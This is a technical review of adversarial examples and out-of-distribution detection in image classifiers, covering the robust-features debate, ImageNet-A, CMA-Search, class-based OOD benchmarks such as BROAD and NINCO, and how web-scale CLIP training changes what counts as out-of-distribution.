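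Another experiment used training images meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Each image was made by starting from an unrelated photograph and changing it until that network's internal features matched those of the original image. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave 85.4% accuracy on the normal test set and 21.9% under attacks of size 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0% for ordinary training on the original images. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data, as well as on the network and how it learns.

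If this account is right, the perturbed dog has the shape of a dog and faint patterns that usually accompany another class. Both features occur in the training distribution, but the combination may be extremely rare. The experiments can explain the classifier's error, but they don't settle whether the perturbed image is in-distribution.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The perturbations might also have added faint traces of visible features. With random targets, the original object doesn't predict the new label, so even a weak trace of the target class could help the new network. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% test accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed rule to deal with this problem. Under that rule,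 visible features point to the wrong label, so learning them lowers test accuracy.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and the network also did well on the original test set. He concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. The original team accepted the comparison but argued that it supports their explanation. If a model labels a horse as a frog because the background is green, a network trained on that label can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is often correct.

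Another objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten similar networks still gave the correct label. The table compares these with ordinary PGD perturbations, both with an L2 limit of 2.5.

| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
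| Fools the network under attack | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels after that training | 27.3% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network mostly learned the visible objects under their shifted labels, so it had learned little or nothing about the target classes from the perturbations. He also built a task with no fragile features, in which a classifier had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones when 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

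The original team replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They hold that fixing a network's flaws won't remove the examples that do. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this and show that the kind of error found depends on the search method. The cause was still under debate in 2025, when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposed superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

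### Photographs chosen by a model's mistakes

Unaltered photographs can fool classifiers too. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such photographs covering 200 of ImageNet's classes. The researchers downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, then removed any that either of two ResNet-50 classifiers got right in any of ten crops, or for which either classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A second filter limited how often the same confusion could appear, and people then picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, the first filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the second left 1,452, and people chose 80 of those.

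Filtering by mistakes turns a distribution P(x) into

P(x | wrong) = P(wrong | x) · P(x) / P(wrong).

For a fixed classifier and an image with one correct label, P(wrong | x) is either 0 or 1. The filter removes every image that the classifier labels correctly and makes each remaining image 1/P(wrong) times as probable. If 11% of images pass, as with the dragonflies, each becomes about nine times as probable. The filter can't add an image that the original distribution couldn't produce.

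ImageNet-A is only roughly a sample from this conditional distribution, because its selection also depended on which two classifiers were used, the limit on repeated confusions and people's choices. The original P(x) also described photographs from the three websites, not ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the difference from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of a network's features. The distance was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, but only 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. These distances don't show how much of the difference comes from the websites and how much from the filtering, since selecting errors from ImageNet's validation set would also change the averages.

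Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs in these 200 classes correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, but the classifiers they tested did far worse on it.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| A newly trained ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| An adversarially trained classifier | 1.68% |
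| A ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million images | 11.41% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

The classifiers in the table weren't used for filtering, so different networks evidently share many weaknesses. Adversarial training didn't help, which suggests that resisting small pixel changes is a different skill from recognising these photographs. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A brought no clear improvement on the other 20%. Large models trained on web images have since scored much higher, so a photograph is a natural adversarial example only relative to particular models.

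Some of the errors involve cues that resemble the fragile features Ilyas and colleagues describe, except that people can see these cues. The classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, associations that are often correct in the training photographs. Their labels for different frames of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

### Searching among known camera and lighting settings

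Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so Madan, Pfister and colleagues created a distribution of images that they could specify completely in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021). A graphics program rendered 3D models of objects from 11 categories against a constant background. Ten numbers described the camera's position, direction, rotation and field of view. Each scene had one to four lights, with eleven numbers describing each light. The researchers sampled the settings uniformly from chosen ranges to produce about half a million training images, and drew test images the same way.

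The paper's method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified test image and tries nearby settings, looking for an error. It stays within the ranges used for training and never adds noise to the pixels. The correct label is always known because the 3D model doesn't change.

| Network | Accuracy on random test images | Camera searches that found an error | Lighting searches that found an error |
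|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT, a transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT, a transformer | 63% | 85% | 51% |

For ResNet18, the settings that caused errors differed from the starting settings by an average of 1.83% of their range for the camera and 6.52% for lighting. Because the settings follow uniform distributions, those that cause errors are about as probable as the nearby ones that don't. The resulting images are therefore in-distribution by support and, in these coordinates, by density.

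The result is less surprising given the networks' accuracy, shown in the accuracy column. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of random test images, and its errors were spread throughout the range of settings, so many correctly classified images would have an error nearby. Camera searches also succeeded least often against the two most accurate networks. This fits the view that adversarial examples are ordinary errors, but it leaves open whether a nearly perfect image classifier would have so many errors within the distribution. Kindermans and Staats's network for drawn curves was much more accurate and had far fewer such errors.

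A simpler experiment shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. Madan and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of points. Each coordinate was drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks with more than 99% accuracy still had an error near almost every correctly classified point unless they had trained on very large samples. The sample needed for robustness grew almost a hundredfold between 20 and 100 dimensions, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points weren't enough. In 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 of the errors to 100,000 training points made no difference.

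The errors lay near the edge of a class, where random samples rarely fall in high dimensions. In 500 dimensions, the average of a point's coordinates in the first class has a standard deviation of only 0.26. A point whose coordinates average 5 is about 19 standard deviations from the centre, even if every coordinate is within its permitted range. Every point in the class has the same density, so this one still belongs to the typical set. A search can find such a point, but a random test set will almost certainly not contain one.

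Madan and colleagues also searched for adversarial views of ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates new views of a scene from one picture. They found small changes of viewpoint that fooled ResNet18 and CLIP. They discarded blurry views but acknowledge that they can't be sure the remaining ones are in-distribution. The rendering experiment is stronger evidence because its distribution is known. It shows that adversarial examples can be in-distribution, but it doesn't show that perturbed photographs are.

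### How an input was chosen and where it lies

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to make a model err. An attacker must supply the input, but it needn't be a slightly altered copy of another image or have any particular position in pixel space, so an adversarial example can be in-distribution.

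The definition separates how an input was chosen from whether it lies in the distribution. In the table, an input is "inside" if the known or assumed source could have produced it directly, and "outside" otherwise.

| | Chosen without looking at the model's answer | Chosen because the model errs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the distribution | The held-out dog, or an image rendered with random settings | The misread dog, or an image found by CMA-Search |
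| Outside the distribution | The grey square, if no photograph can be perfectly uniform | The perturbed dog, if the off-manifold hypothesis is right |

The misclassified dog picture is in-distribution if it comes from ImageNet's validation set. It is in the right-hand column because someone selected it for its error, but under this definition it is adversarial only if an attacker supplied it. A picture from CMA-Search would be both adversarial and in-distribution if an attacker used it, but the same picture could also appear by chance in an ordinary test.

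Gilmer, Adams and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they may submit. Some have to start from a given image and make only changes that nobody can notice. Others may change the image visibly as long as they preserve its content. For instance, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to avoid an automatic copyright filter, because viewers will put up with the cropping. Others may submit any input that doesn't look suspicious, and some may submit any input at all.

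If the attacker's procedure doesn't depend on the defender's model, the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. Otherwise, the inputs change whenever the defender changes the model. ImageNet-A is now a fixed set, so developers can build models that do better on it, but selecting new photographs that those models misclassify would produce a different set.

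An attacker who can choose among ordinary photographs may not need to leave the distribution. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of independent draws from its training distribution, and the attacker can check its answers in advance. The chance of finding at least one error is 63% among 100 such photographs and over 99% among 500. The 1% error rate is still correct for random draws, but the attacker submits only photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

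## Defining the distribution by object class

Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection counts an image as in-distribution (ID) if its true class is one the model was trained to recognize, and as OOD if it isn't. Appearance doesn't matter, so a sketch of a dog is ID even for a classifier whose training images of dogs were all photographs. To apply this rule, you need only the class list and someone who can name the object. Unlike a density threshold, the rule doesn't depend on which coordinates represent the image.

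### How the class rule works

In a survey of the field, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that for most tasks "distribution" should mean "label distribution", so OOD images must not share any labels with the training data. They express this as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where Y is the label. Taken literally, the formula also covers label shift, such as the reserve with nine wolves to every husky, where no new class appears. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give a stricter version:

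Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅, so P_train(y) = 0 for every y in Y_test.

Here Y_train is the set of classes in the training data, Y_test is the set of classes in the OOD data, and the formula requires that the two sets share no classes.

Under this rule, all six dog images are ID, including the perturbed dog and the misread dog, and the unlisted animal is OOD. The grey square has no true class, so the rule doesn't cover it. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) fills this gap by calling an image OOD if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background, which makes the grey square OOD.

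Yang, Zhou and colleagues allow exceptions, because a medical classifier may need to be cautious enough to reject any scan that deviates from its training data, even if the patient has a disease on the class list. They therefore offer a second definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The boundary then depends on what the developers want from the model as well as on the class list.

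### The argument for ignoring appearance

Early benchmarks fitted the class rule poorly. Researchers would train a classifier on CIFAR-10 and test whether a detector could reject random noise, house numbers or scenes. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) objected that low-level image statistics are enough to tell such images from CIFAR-10. They suspected that detectors were getting better at recognising the quirks of each dataset. Liu and He later confirmed with their dataset-guessing game that networks are very good at this. Ahmed and Courville also pointed out that Tiny ImageNet, often used as OOD data for CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes.

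They argue that a useful system should keep working when the camera or the file compression changes, and should raise a warning when the object is new. A model that became less certain about a familiar object because its surroundings were unfamiliar would in effect be biased. Which changes matter depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, but a model that recognises objects should still recognise the bed.

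They recommend holding out one class of a dataset, training a classifier on the rest, and measuring how well a detector flags images of the missing class, then repeating this for each class. Because all the images come from the same dataset, differences in how images were collected are much less useful to the detector. They proposed this test for CIFAR-10 and for groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as 12 kinds of hound, 9 kinds of snake and 6 kinds of spider.

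In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues consider appearance and class separately, which gives four categories. The examples in brackets apply their scheme to the eight images.

| | Shows a training class | Shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the training images | In-distribution (held-out dog) | Near OOD (unlisted animal) |
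| Looks different | Shifted (dog sketch) | Far OOD (grey square) |

They complain that researchers choose pairs of datasets fairly arbitrarily and that the popular pairs have become too easy. One transformer separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC above 0.995. They therefore trained image generators to produce near-OOD and shifted images, and leading detectors did worse on these than on the usual pairs.

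However, Mukhoti and colleagues used an ensemble of classifiers to select the generated images, and no person decided whether they showed a new class. They kept near-OOD images on which the classifiers disagreed by a moderate amount. This filter removes any picture of a new object that all the classifiers confidently mistake for the same training class, the kind a detector most needs to catch.

### One image on both sides of the line

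Under the class rule, an image of a known class also stays ID when its appearance changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a blurry dog image, which is still ID because a model should recognise it as a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier benchmarks for leaving out such images or treating them as OOD. Treating them as OOD contradicts the goal that a model should generalise beyond its training distribution. In *full-spectrum* detection, the detector must accept these images and still reject new classes. The best existing detectors did significantly worse in this setting.

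*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduces BROAD, a benchmark that treats ImageNet as ID and five kinds of image as OOD: new classes, adversarial perturbations, computer-generated images, corrupted images and photographs that show several training classes. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs altered by software, and include some with the strongest level of defocus blur. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also use ImageNet-C, but they count its images as ID when testing for new classes, so a blurred photograph of a dog can be ID in their experiments and OOD in BROAD.

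The table applies the two rules to several images.

| Image | Full-spectrum detection | BROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog | ID | OOD |
| Perturbed dog | ID | OOD |
| Computer-generated picture of a listed dog breed | ID | OOD |
| Listed dog beside a listed cat | ID | OOD |
| Unlisted animal | OOD | OOD |

Defining the distribution by object class changes what counts as a good result. Suppose a detector gives blurred photographs the same distribution of scores as sharp ones. Under full-spectrum detection this is ideal, but the detector's AUROC on BROAD's blurred images is 0.5, the same as guessing.

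Guille-Escuret and colleagues count these images as OOD mainly because raising a warning may be easier than giving the right answer. People may also want to know that a picture is computer-generated even when the classifier labels it correctly. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that no single label is correct for a photograph that shows several training classes. In their example, a system for spotting dangerous objects is given a picture of a knife and a hat, labels it "hat" and classifies it as safe.

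The disadvantage is that a warning can cause a correct answer to be discarded. In one experiment by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, a transformer labelled 85.3% of images correctly before an attack designed for a different network, and 77.1% after it. Their main test still counts every perturbed image as OOD. They recognise this problem and also run a version in which the detector has to flag only the images that the model got wrong because of the change.

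The next table gives AUROCs for three detectors on the same transformer. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the highest class probability as the score. ViM combines the classifier's raw class scores with a measure of how far the image's features lie outside the directions in which training features mostly vary. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features lie from those of the training classes, here averaged over all the network's layers.

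| Type of OOD image | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Corruptions | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Computer-generated images | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Several training classes | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

ViM is the best of the three at detecting new classes but performs close to chance on adversarial perturbations. The Mahalanobis detector usually gives a photograph with several listed objects a *lower* anomaly score than an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also combined several scores in one model, which raised the average over the five types from 0.78 for the best single score to 0.84. Under full-spectrum detection, much of this improvement would count against the combined detector, because it comes from rejecting images of known classes.

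### Listed objects in OOD test sets

The class rule is harder to apply than it seems, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many common things that it is hard to find photographs without any of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from these classes in 400 random images from each of the main OOD test sets for ImageNet, leaving out unclear cases.

| OOD test set | Images that contain an ImageNet class |
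|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy (other ImageNet classes) | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet classes) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O (other ImageNet classes) | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

"Other ImageNet classes" here means classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes come. In some cases the class names overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In others the listed object is there by chance, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

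These errors limit how well even a perfect detector can score. Suppose a detector rejects every image in Places that is truly OOD and accepts 95% of those containing a listed object. Its measured false-positive rate would be 0.595 × 0.95, or about 57%, even though it accepted no OOD images. If the mislabelled images scored like ordinary ImageNet photographs, its AUROC would be about 0.70.

They can also penalise the better of two models. One test photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A transformer recognised the pole with high confidence and accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker network recognised nothing and rejected the image, which counted as correct.

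Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two detectors on the transformer before and after removing such images. On Species, the false-positive rate fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and distorted the comparison between them.

They then built a new test set, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They often had to do research to decide what counted as OOD. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class is labelled both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean species. A northern elephant seal could count as OOD because it has no external ears and so isn't a sea lion, which is an ImageNet class.

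Their best detector overall, the Mahalanobis score on a transformer, still accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which the model often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it often confused with bagels. Fur seals can be distinguished from sea lions in photographs, since a classifier that had learned "fur seal" as a class labelled 92% of them correctly. The fur seals could therefore be clearly OOD to an expert even though the detector accepted almost all of them.

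Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested 17 kinds of simple artificial image, including plain grey ones. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, both ViM and the Mahalanobis detector accepted every grey image, while MSP rejected them all. The method that does best on photographs of new classes can therefore fail on a plain grey image. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider this a practical risk because a faulty or covered camera can produce an almost uniform picture.

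### Separating new classes from new appearance

A clean test set may still look different from ImageNet if its photographs come from another source. A detector could then flag images because of their source and get credit for detecting new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to prevent this by taking all their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected them in the same way as the images of the 1,000 classes.

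They first removed ImageNet's 1,000 classes, together with any broader or narrower classes in the WordNet hierarchy. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream. They also removed every kind of living thing, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. For example, WordNet doesn't place cattle under "herbivore", although ImageNet-21K's herbivore pictures show cattle. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the ImageNet ones, which ruled out violas (too similar to violins) and aqualungs (nearly always on a scuba diver). The final set has 31,807 images from 637 classes. It has no animal classes, so it can't test a case like the unlisted animal.

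The class rule also assumes that we know which classes the model learned. Suppose a classifier's only labels are "dog" and "vehicle", and it is given an image of a cat. The cat is OOD according to the class list. But the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is an unfamiliar example of a known class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky dealt with this by treating each ImageNet class as the broadest category that still separates it from the others, and removing OOD candidates that fell within those categories. This reduces the ambiguity, but their test therefore uses broader classes than those on the model's list.

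The table gives average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks. Max-Logit uses the highest raw class score, before the network converts the scores to probabilities. ASH-B removes the weaker features and sets the rest to the same value. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of ImageNet classes instead of photographs.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
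|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |

The newer methods beat MSP by 3.3 to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another source, but this advantage almost disappears on ImageNet-OOD. Contamination probably isn't the main reason, because OpenImage-O has few mislabelled images. The last column shows that appearance can affect the score more than class does. ViM scored a sketch of a listed object as more unusual than a photograph of an unlisted one in about two out of three comparisons. The dog sketch would probably set off this detector before many photographs of unlisted objects did.

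Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky matched the two kinds of image by distance from ImageNet, to rule out that the changed images were simply further away. They measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a network trained on a different image collection. At equal distances, ViM and two other recent detectors were still better at flagging art and other renditions of listed classes than photographs of new classes. They didn't find such a clear difference for MSP.

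They also applied the detectors to five networks with random weights, which had no training distribution. The AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was close to 0.5, as it should be. But the detectors flagged heavily blurred images as OOD and scored noisy images as more in-distribution than clean ones. Some sensitivity to appearance therefore comes from the network's structure and the scoring formula. The test doesn't show how much of this sensitivity remains after training.

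Even Max-Logit's small gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD has little to do with detecting new classes. Both methods ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. Max-Logit gained by scoring misclassified ImageNet photographs as more ID. This helps under the class rule, since those photographs are ID, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants the detector to warn of classification mistakes.

These results come from convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that several methods using internal features clearly outperformed MSP when applied to a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Better features could explain this, but so could differences in appearance, because most of NINCO's photographs come from sources other than ImageNet.

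### What confidence and feature distance measure

Li and colleagues argue that better test sets won't solve the underlying problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its training classes, so its outputs and features are useful for telling those classes apart. To tell whether an image comes from a different distribution, we need to compare it with what that distribution might contain, as a likelihood ratio does.

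Detectors such as MSP in effect ask, "Is the model uncertain which training label to assign?" To see how this can go wrong, suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and converts raw scores a and b into probabilities by

P(cat) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

A photograph of an aeroplane has some features that the network associates with cats, so it scores 6 for cat and 1 for dog. This gives it a 99.3% probability of being a cat, and the detector accepts it. A photograph of a cat beside a dog scores 6 for both, so each class has a probability of 50% and the detector may reject it. The two probabilities must add up to 1, and the network has no output for "neither" or "both".

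Li and colleagues found a similar result with real images. They trained a small network to separate cars from trucks and showed it dogs. Its confidence that the dogs were trucks was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence about real trucks. Li and colleagues also selected ImageNet photographs for which people had listed several valid labels. These photographs come from the same distribution as the training data, but the networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The class rule would also count most of these photographs as ID, whereas BROAD treats photographs with several prominent training classes as OOD.

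One of their other examples is weaker. Confidence-based detectors did no better than guessing on the "striped" class of the Textures dataset, which Li and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in this class often show zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class, so some of the confident answers may have been correct.

Detectors based on features ask a different question: "Are this image's features far from those of the training images?" The Mahalanobis detector finds the nearest class centre by calculating

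min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where e(x) is the list of features for image x, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. Dividing by this variation means that a difference counts for more in a direction where training images vary little.

This fails if the network never learned the feature that matters, as with the dogs that looked like cats to a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It can also fail because most features are irrelevant. Suppose there are 512 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and a new class differs from a training class by 3 in just one of them. Squared distances for training images average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the new class adds only 9. If we knew to use only 32 features, including the right one, the average would be 32 with a standard deviation of 8, and the extra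 9 would be much easier to notice.

Li and colleagues estimated the size of both problems for four networks trained on ImageNet. In their *oracle* test, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images, then tested it on other images from the same two sets. Although the oracle had seen OOD images in advance, which a real detector never does, it couldn't clearly separate the sets on the harder tests. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because the oracle could draw only a flat boundary and a more flexible one might separate the same features better.

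They then let the Mahalanobis detector use only the directions that worked best for a given OOD set. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so no single choice worked for all three. Developers can't know which directions to keep without knowing what the new images will look like.

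Using many models instead of one doesn't fully solve this. If several networks disagree about an image, the training data may not determine its label. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited photographs of cars and trucks, the networks could agree completely about a photograph of a dog, even though dogs aren't one of their classes. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues got worse at detecting images from other classes as they added training images.

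### Training on outliers

Another remedy is to show the classifier some OOD images during training. In *outlier exposure*, the network minimises

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)],

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the second term. The network thus learns to label the ID images correctly and to be uncertain about the outliers.

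Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier in the ordinary way and another with outliers. Training with outliers improved detection of most sets of new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of CIFAR-10's own classes that came from other datasets or had corruptions such as blur and noise. Training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar images seems to have made it worse at recognising familiar objects that looked different.

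This is a serious problem under the class rule, which requires the model to handle the blurred dog and the dog sketch. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that many detectors only process the outputs of a trained classifier and so leave its accuracy unchanged. This applies to MSP, for example, but not to methods that retrain the network.

Adding an explicit "something else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which were more closely related to keyboards and porcupines. They conclude that this approach works only when the training outliers resemble the OOD images the network later receives, which is often unrealistic.

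### Whether detectors are still useful

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't answer the question Li and colleagues want it to. Many images of new classes produce low confidence or unusual features, and some detectors had AUROCs above 0.95 on BROAD's new classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues also concluded that many detectors work better than their earlier scores suggested. But the best method varies with the network and the OOD images, so a good score in one setting may not carry over to another.

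Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, argue that this variation is regular enough to predict. They compared many detectors on networks trained on four small-image datasets, and grouped the OOD sets as near, mid or far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. Images of house numbers, for example, were "mid" for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but "far" for those trained on Tiny ImageNet.

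On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for near OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for images further from the training distribution. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then took eight measurements of how tightly a network's features cluster by class and how well those features line up with its final layer. They used these measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors for a different type of network, without using any OOD images for that network. They measured *regret*, the performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available. Average regret was 55% to 80% lower than for the strongest single detector used everywhere.

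This result probably overstates the practical benefit. The regret calculation uses whichever shortlisted detector performed best on the OOD images, but a developer without such images wouldn't know which one to pick. A longer shortlist can also reduce regret simply by including more candidates. Low regret means only that a detector is close to the best available, which may still miss many new objects.

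Larger models and more varied training data also help, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A network trained on many kinds of image is more likely to have features that separate a new class from the listed ones. But even the largest DINOv2 model they tested, trained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% error in the oracle test on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical detector performed well below the oracle. When set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, MSP on this model accepted 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 77% for a much smaller network trained on ImageNet alone.

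Some of the improvement may come from models having already seen the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues report a sharp rise in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for models that had trained on ImageNet-21K before learning the 1,000 classes, although their accuracy on those classes hardly changed. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this earlier training didn't particularly help with classes that also appear in ImageNet-21K. The two findings may be compatible. ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from ImageNet-21K, while nearly all of NINCO's come from elsewhere, so having seen the photographs may matter more than having seen the class.

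## Models trained on images from across the web

People checked the photographs in ImageNet, but models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of images and captions that programs copied from web pages. LAION-400M, the collection used to train an open version of CLIP, contains about 400 million such pairs, and nobody removed the blurred photographs, badly compressed files, sketches or cartoons. Researchers treated all of these as out-of-distribution for ImageNet classifiers, but CLIP was trained on images of these kinds.

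CLIP also has no fixed list of classes. It learns to give an image and its caption similar features. To use it as a classifier, researchers write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and pick the class whose caption best matches the image. They can choose the classes after training, so there is no list of training classes for the class rule to use.

### Blur and sketches in the training set

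In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C, the source of BROAD's corrupted images. Its distortions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The blurred dog could have come from this collection. Because ImageNet's training photographs were mostly free of such distortions, accuracy on ImageNet-C seemed to measure how well a classifier handled new kinds of images.

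In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these distortions are no longer OOD for models trained on web images. They searched LAION-400M for the distortions' names and related words, and easily found images with similar damage.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that *renditions*, its term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images, make up at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, or about 16 million images. ImageNet's training set also contains renditions, at least 0.4% of the total, or about 5,000 images. This version of LAION therefore has roughly 3,000 times as many.

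### Removing the images most like the test images

CLIP recognises sketches much better than ImageNet classifiers do. It might simply have trained on near-copies of the test sketches. To find out, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed training images that were unusually similar to the test images:

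1. They computed CLIP features for every image and measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine of the angle between their features, which is 1 when the features point in the same direction.
2. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They removed every LAION image x that was more similar to t than that image was, so that s(t, x) > max over x′ in ImageNet of s(t, x′).
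4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

Suppose the ImageNet photograph most similar to the dog sketch has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The rule removes a LAION sketch with a similarity of 0.7 but keeps one with a similarity of 0.5. No image left in LAION is then more similar to the dog sketch than that photograph is.

For the test set ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the training data. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%. When the researchers applied the rule to six test sets at once, they removed 12.4 million images, and accuracy on the sketches was 44.1%.

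Similar training images seem to help. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of test sketches when LAION contained near-copies of them, and 35% of those with the least similar counterparts. The difference may be partly because sketches with many close counterparts are more conventional and easier to recognise. The removal experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

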